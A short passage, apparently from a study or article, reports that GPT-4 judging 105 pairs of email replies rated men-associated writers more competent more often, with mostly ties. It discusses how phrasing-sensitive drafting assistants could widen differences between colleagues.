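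It is also unclear whether colleagues would notice, since no human readers judged the replies. GPT-4 compared 105 pairs and judged the writer of the man-associated version more competent in 25 cases and the other writer more competent in 11, but most comparisons were ties.

An assistant whose drafts vary with the phrasing of the request could still create new differences. Many people write casually to a chatbot but formally to their boss. Two colleagues might write equally formal emails on their own, but if one hedges when asking for a draft, the assistant may make their emails less alike.
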